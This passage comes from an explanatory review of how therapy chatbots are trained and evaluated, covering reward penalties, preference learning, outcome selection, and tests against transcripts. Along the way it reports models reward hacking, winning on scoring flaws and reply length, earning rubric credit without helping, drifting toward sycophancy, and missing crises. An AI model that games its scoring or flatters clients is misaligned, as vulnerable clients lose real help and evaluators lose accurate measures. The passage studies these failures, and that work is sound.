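When Huang and colleagues removed the safety penalty, training still raised the model's average skill from 0.16 to 0.53 by Claude's scoring, and its score for understanding the client was higher than with the penalty (0.87 compared with 0.77). But the model failed to address a crisis in 70% of sessions, compared with 60% before training and 10% with the penalty. The penalty made these failures much less common, but developers can penalise only the failures they have thought of.

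The size of the penalty is also unclear. In the formula, missing a crisis subtracts 0.1 from the reward, less than the 0.17 that one extra point on a single skill adds. However, the researchers describe the reward elsewhere as an average. If the program averaged the nine skills, one missed crisis would cancel out more than five extra points.

One published session shows how a reply can earn credit on the scale without clearly helping. The simulated client feels anxious about being intimate with a partner again and says that letting their guard down feels like risking everything. The trained model replies, "You're describing a pattern of catastrophizing—assuming the worst without evidence." In their notes, the researchers credit this reply with identifying an automatic thought, a standard step in CBT. But the model hasn't asked what happened before. If the partner had been violent or unfaithful,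 the client would have plenty of evidence for the fear. The model asks no questions in the published session and goes on to assign homework.

Rewarding a model for the client's reaction has a different weakness, because the model could earn points by agreeing with everything the client says. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) describes a reward of up to one point when a simulated client's emotional state improves and a penalty of up to one point when it worsens. A second reward, for moving through the stages of counselling, gives the model a reason to do more than please the client. This reward is larger when the client is feeling well, which should discourage the model from hurrying someone who is upset.

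Scores for the helper can also improve more than measures of the client's progress. *PsychAgent* (2026), which describes a system that builds counselling skills over time, reports its largest gains in planning and CTRS scores, and smaller gains in the client's progress.

### Choosing between candidate replies

Therapists can usually pick the better of two replies faster than they can write a good one, but developers often have a model do most of the choosing. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) collected 26,483 client messages from sources including CounselChat, Psych8k and MentalChat16K. They discarded the helpers' replies and had models from a pool of 20 write four new ones for each message. GPT-4o scored these on seven principles, such as empathy, clarity and encouraging the client's autonomy. The training data was about 34,000 pairs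 of replies with clearly different scores.

Two psychotherapists checked 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 87% and, on average, with GPT-4o's choices on 88.5%. That is good agreement, but the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear gap in quality, which are the easiest to judge.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o compare Llama's replies with its own. Llama won 29% of the comparisons before training and 73% after training on the fixed collection of pairs. When it wrote new replies in each round and trained on the best and worst of them, it won 87%. This fell to 77% when the researchers asked for replies about as long as GPT-4o's, so longer answers accounted for part of the lead. The psychotherapists also preferred the trained model overall. TherapyGym's results also favour training on a model's fresh attempts over a fixed set of choices.

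In tests with the fixed pairs, Llama's win rate rose and then fell as training continued. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring. A more basic limit is that choosing between two replies can't teach a model to refer someone to a doctor if neither reply does so. In one of their examples, a client describes fearing that people were trying to poison them and that relatives would kill them, and suspects the cause is more than anxiety. GPT-4o's reply and the trained model's reply both ask about other symptoms, and the trained model wins by acknowledging the client's feelings in more detail. Neither suggests seeing a doctor, although fears like these can be an early sign of psychosis. The researchers say that a therapist should review the model's replies before a client sees them.

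Clients' preferences can also guide training. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) uses rankings from 335 people who have experienced mental health problems. The researchers trained a separate scoring model for each of six qualities, including empathy, safety and autonomy. Training a chatbot on several of these qualities together worked better than training it on one, and may keep it from becoming warm at the expense of the others. But people tend to prefer replies that take their side, so training on clients' preferences may increase sycophancy more than training on therapists' preferences does.

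All these judgements concern single replies or short exchanges. *PRMB* (2026) tests scoring models on CBT across six sessions, and finds them better at telling good replies from bad than at picking the best. This matters most in later sessions, when small harms can add up.

### Keeping the sessions that worked

Training only on sessions after which clients got better would come closest to what clients want. Therapy platforms that track symptoms could do this, but there seems to be no published study of a chatbot trained on real sessions selected by how clients' symptoms changed.

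The difficulty is that a client's improvement depends on the client as well as the helper. Suppose two therapists each see 100 clients, and the second is better with every kind of client but takes more of the severe cases:

| | Therapist A | Therapist B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild problems | 56 of 80 improve (70%) | 16 of 20 improve (80%) |
| Severe problems | 4 of 20 improve (20%) | 24 of 80 improve (30%) |
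| All clients | 60 of 100 improve | 40 of 100 improve |

If a developer keeps one session from each client who improved, 60% of the training data will come from the worse therapist. Half of the 200 clients had severe problems, but only 28 of the 100 who improved did, so the model would also train on fewer sessions with the people who most need skilled help.

A developer could correct for this by comparing each client's progress with that of others who were equally ill at the start. But records rarely include everything that affects recovery, such as a new job or a supportive partner. Clients also tend to start therapy when they feel worst, so many would improve somewhat with any helper. Clients who stop coming may leave no final measurement.

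Selecting single turns avoids some of these problems but creates another. Suppose a developer keeps only the helper's turns that come just before a client sounds happier. The woman planning to post her sister's private texts would probably sound happier if the helper agreed with her, and more upset if the helper asked her to wait. This method would therefore keep replies that only soothe and discard many that challenge a client in ways that help later.

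The nearest published work, *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), relates therapists' empathy and exploration to how much clients disclose and what negative emotions they express within sessions, using about 2,000 hours of Alexander Street transcripts. The 1,573 sessions come from only 37 clients, and the researchers adjust for differences between them. A developer who kept the sessions with the most disclosure without this adjustment might mainly be selecting talkative people.

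### Using transcripts only as tests

Developers can also keep transcripts out of training and use them to test a finished model. They could give the model the transcript of the session with the man in debt, ending just after he mentions his brother, then have it write the next reply and ask clinicians to compare its reply with the counsellor's. A few hundred well-chosen moments might be enough, which would mean asking far fewer clients for permission. The test doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't memorise the sessions. The developer still has to store the transcripts securely and run them through a model, so it still needs clients' consent.

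Researchers can also use transcripts to test how well a model judges counselling. Huang and colleagues had Claude score the 133 AnnoMI sessions without telling it which ones demonstrated poor technique. The good sessions averaged 0.41 and the poor ones 0.13. Claude also found inappropriate medical advice in 48% of the poor sessions and 7% of the good ones. AnnoMI's sessions are demonstrations, although Huang and colleagues describe them as real therapy. A deliberately bad performance is probably easier to spot than ordinary mediocre work.

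Claude was less reliable at judging safety in the 116 simulated sessions that the team's clinicians labelled. The clinicians found a mishandled risk of self-harm or harm to others in 26 of the sessions used for this comparison. Claude caught 21 of them, but 31 of its 52 flags were false alarms. An earlier version of the paper by Huang and colleagues put Claude's accuracy on safety at 99%. The clinicians' labels could also help test risk detectors, but only a little, because there are few of them and they mark a helper's failure to respond to danger, not the danger itself.

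A recorded session can fairly test only one of a model's replies at a time, because the client's next line responds to the counsellor, not the model. This method therefore misses failures that build up over a conversation, and developers still need simulated clients or closely supervised trials to find them. Public transcripts have the further problem that they may already be in the model's pretraining data.

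### Comparison with instructing a strong model

A cheaper alternative to all five approaches is to write good instructions for a strong general-purpose model. In *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, told Hepburn that prompting a model to act as a therapist is probably the least effective way to get evidence-based replies. He described giving the model documents to consult, another common technique, as similar in style to prompting. He prefers to change the model's weights using expert data, as his team did with its expert-written dialogues. But he has a stake in that method, and the Therabot trial used Falcon and Llama 2, which are far weaker than current models.

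TherapyGym's results are more favourable to instructions. Better instructions raised the small model's score from 0.20 to 0.47 and did slightly better than reward training on interpersonal effectiveness. The reward-trained model scored 0.61 overall. In a separate test, six larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, scored between 0.61 and 0.83 without any training in TherapyGym. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different simulated clients, but reward training seems mostly to have given a small model skills that larger ones already had.

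The evidence for preference training has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o little more than an instruction to act as a professional psychotherapist and answer the client, so their trained model's 87% win rate doesn't show that it would beat GPT-4o with the seven principles in its instructions. SonderMind has both a heavily instructed model and a fine-tuned one but hasn't published a direct comparison. Selection by outcome has no results to compare. Using transcripts as tests doesn't compete with prompting, because a developer who relies on instructions needs good tests just as much.

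General-purpose models may already reflect clinicians' judgement. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses in sensitive conversations, had outside mental health experts review them, and used them to train and test ChatGPT. Psychiatrists and psychologists then examined more than 1,800 responses. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o in difficult conversations with users who seemed too attached to the chatbot. A developer who starts from such a model benefits from this work without collecting any sessions.

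Training is still clearly useful when a developer can't send conversations to an outside company. A crisis line that must run a small model on its own computers can't rely on the abilities of the largest models. Reward training could improve the small model for hundreds of dollars without using any of the clients' words, but the model would still fail in some crises, so it would be unsafe to leave unsupervised.
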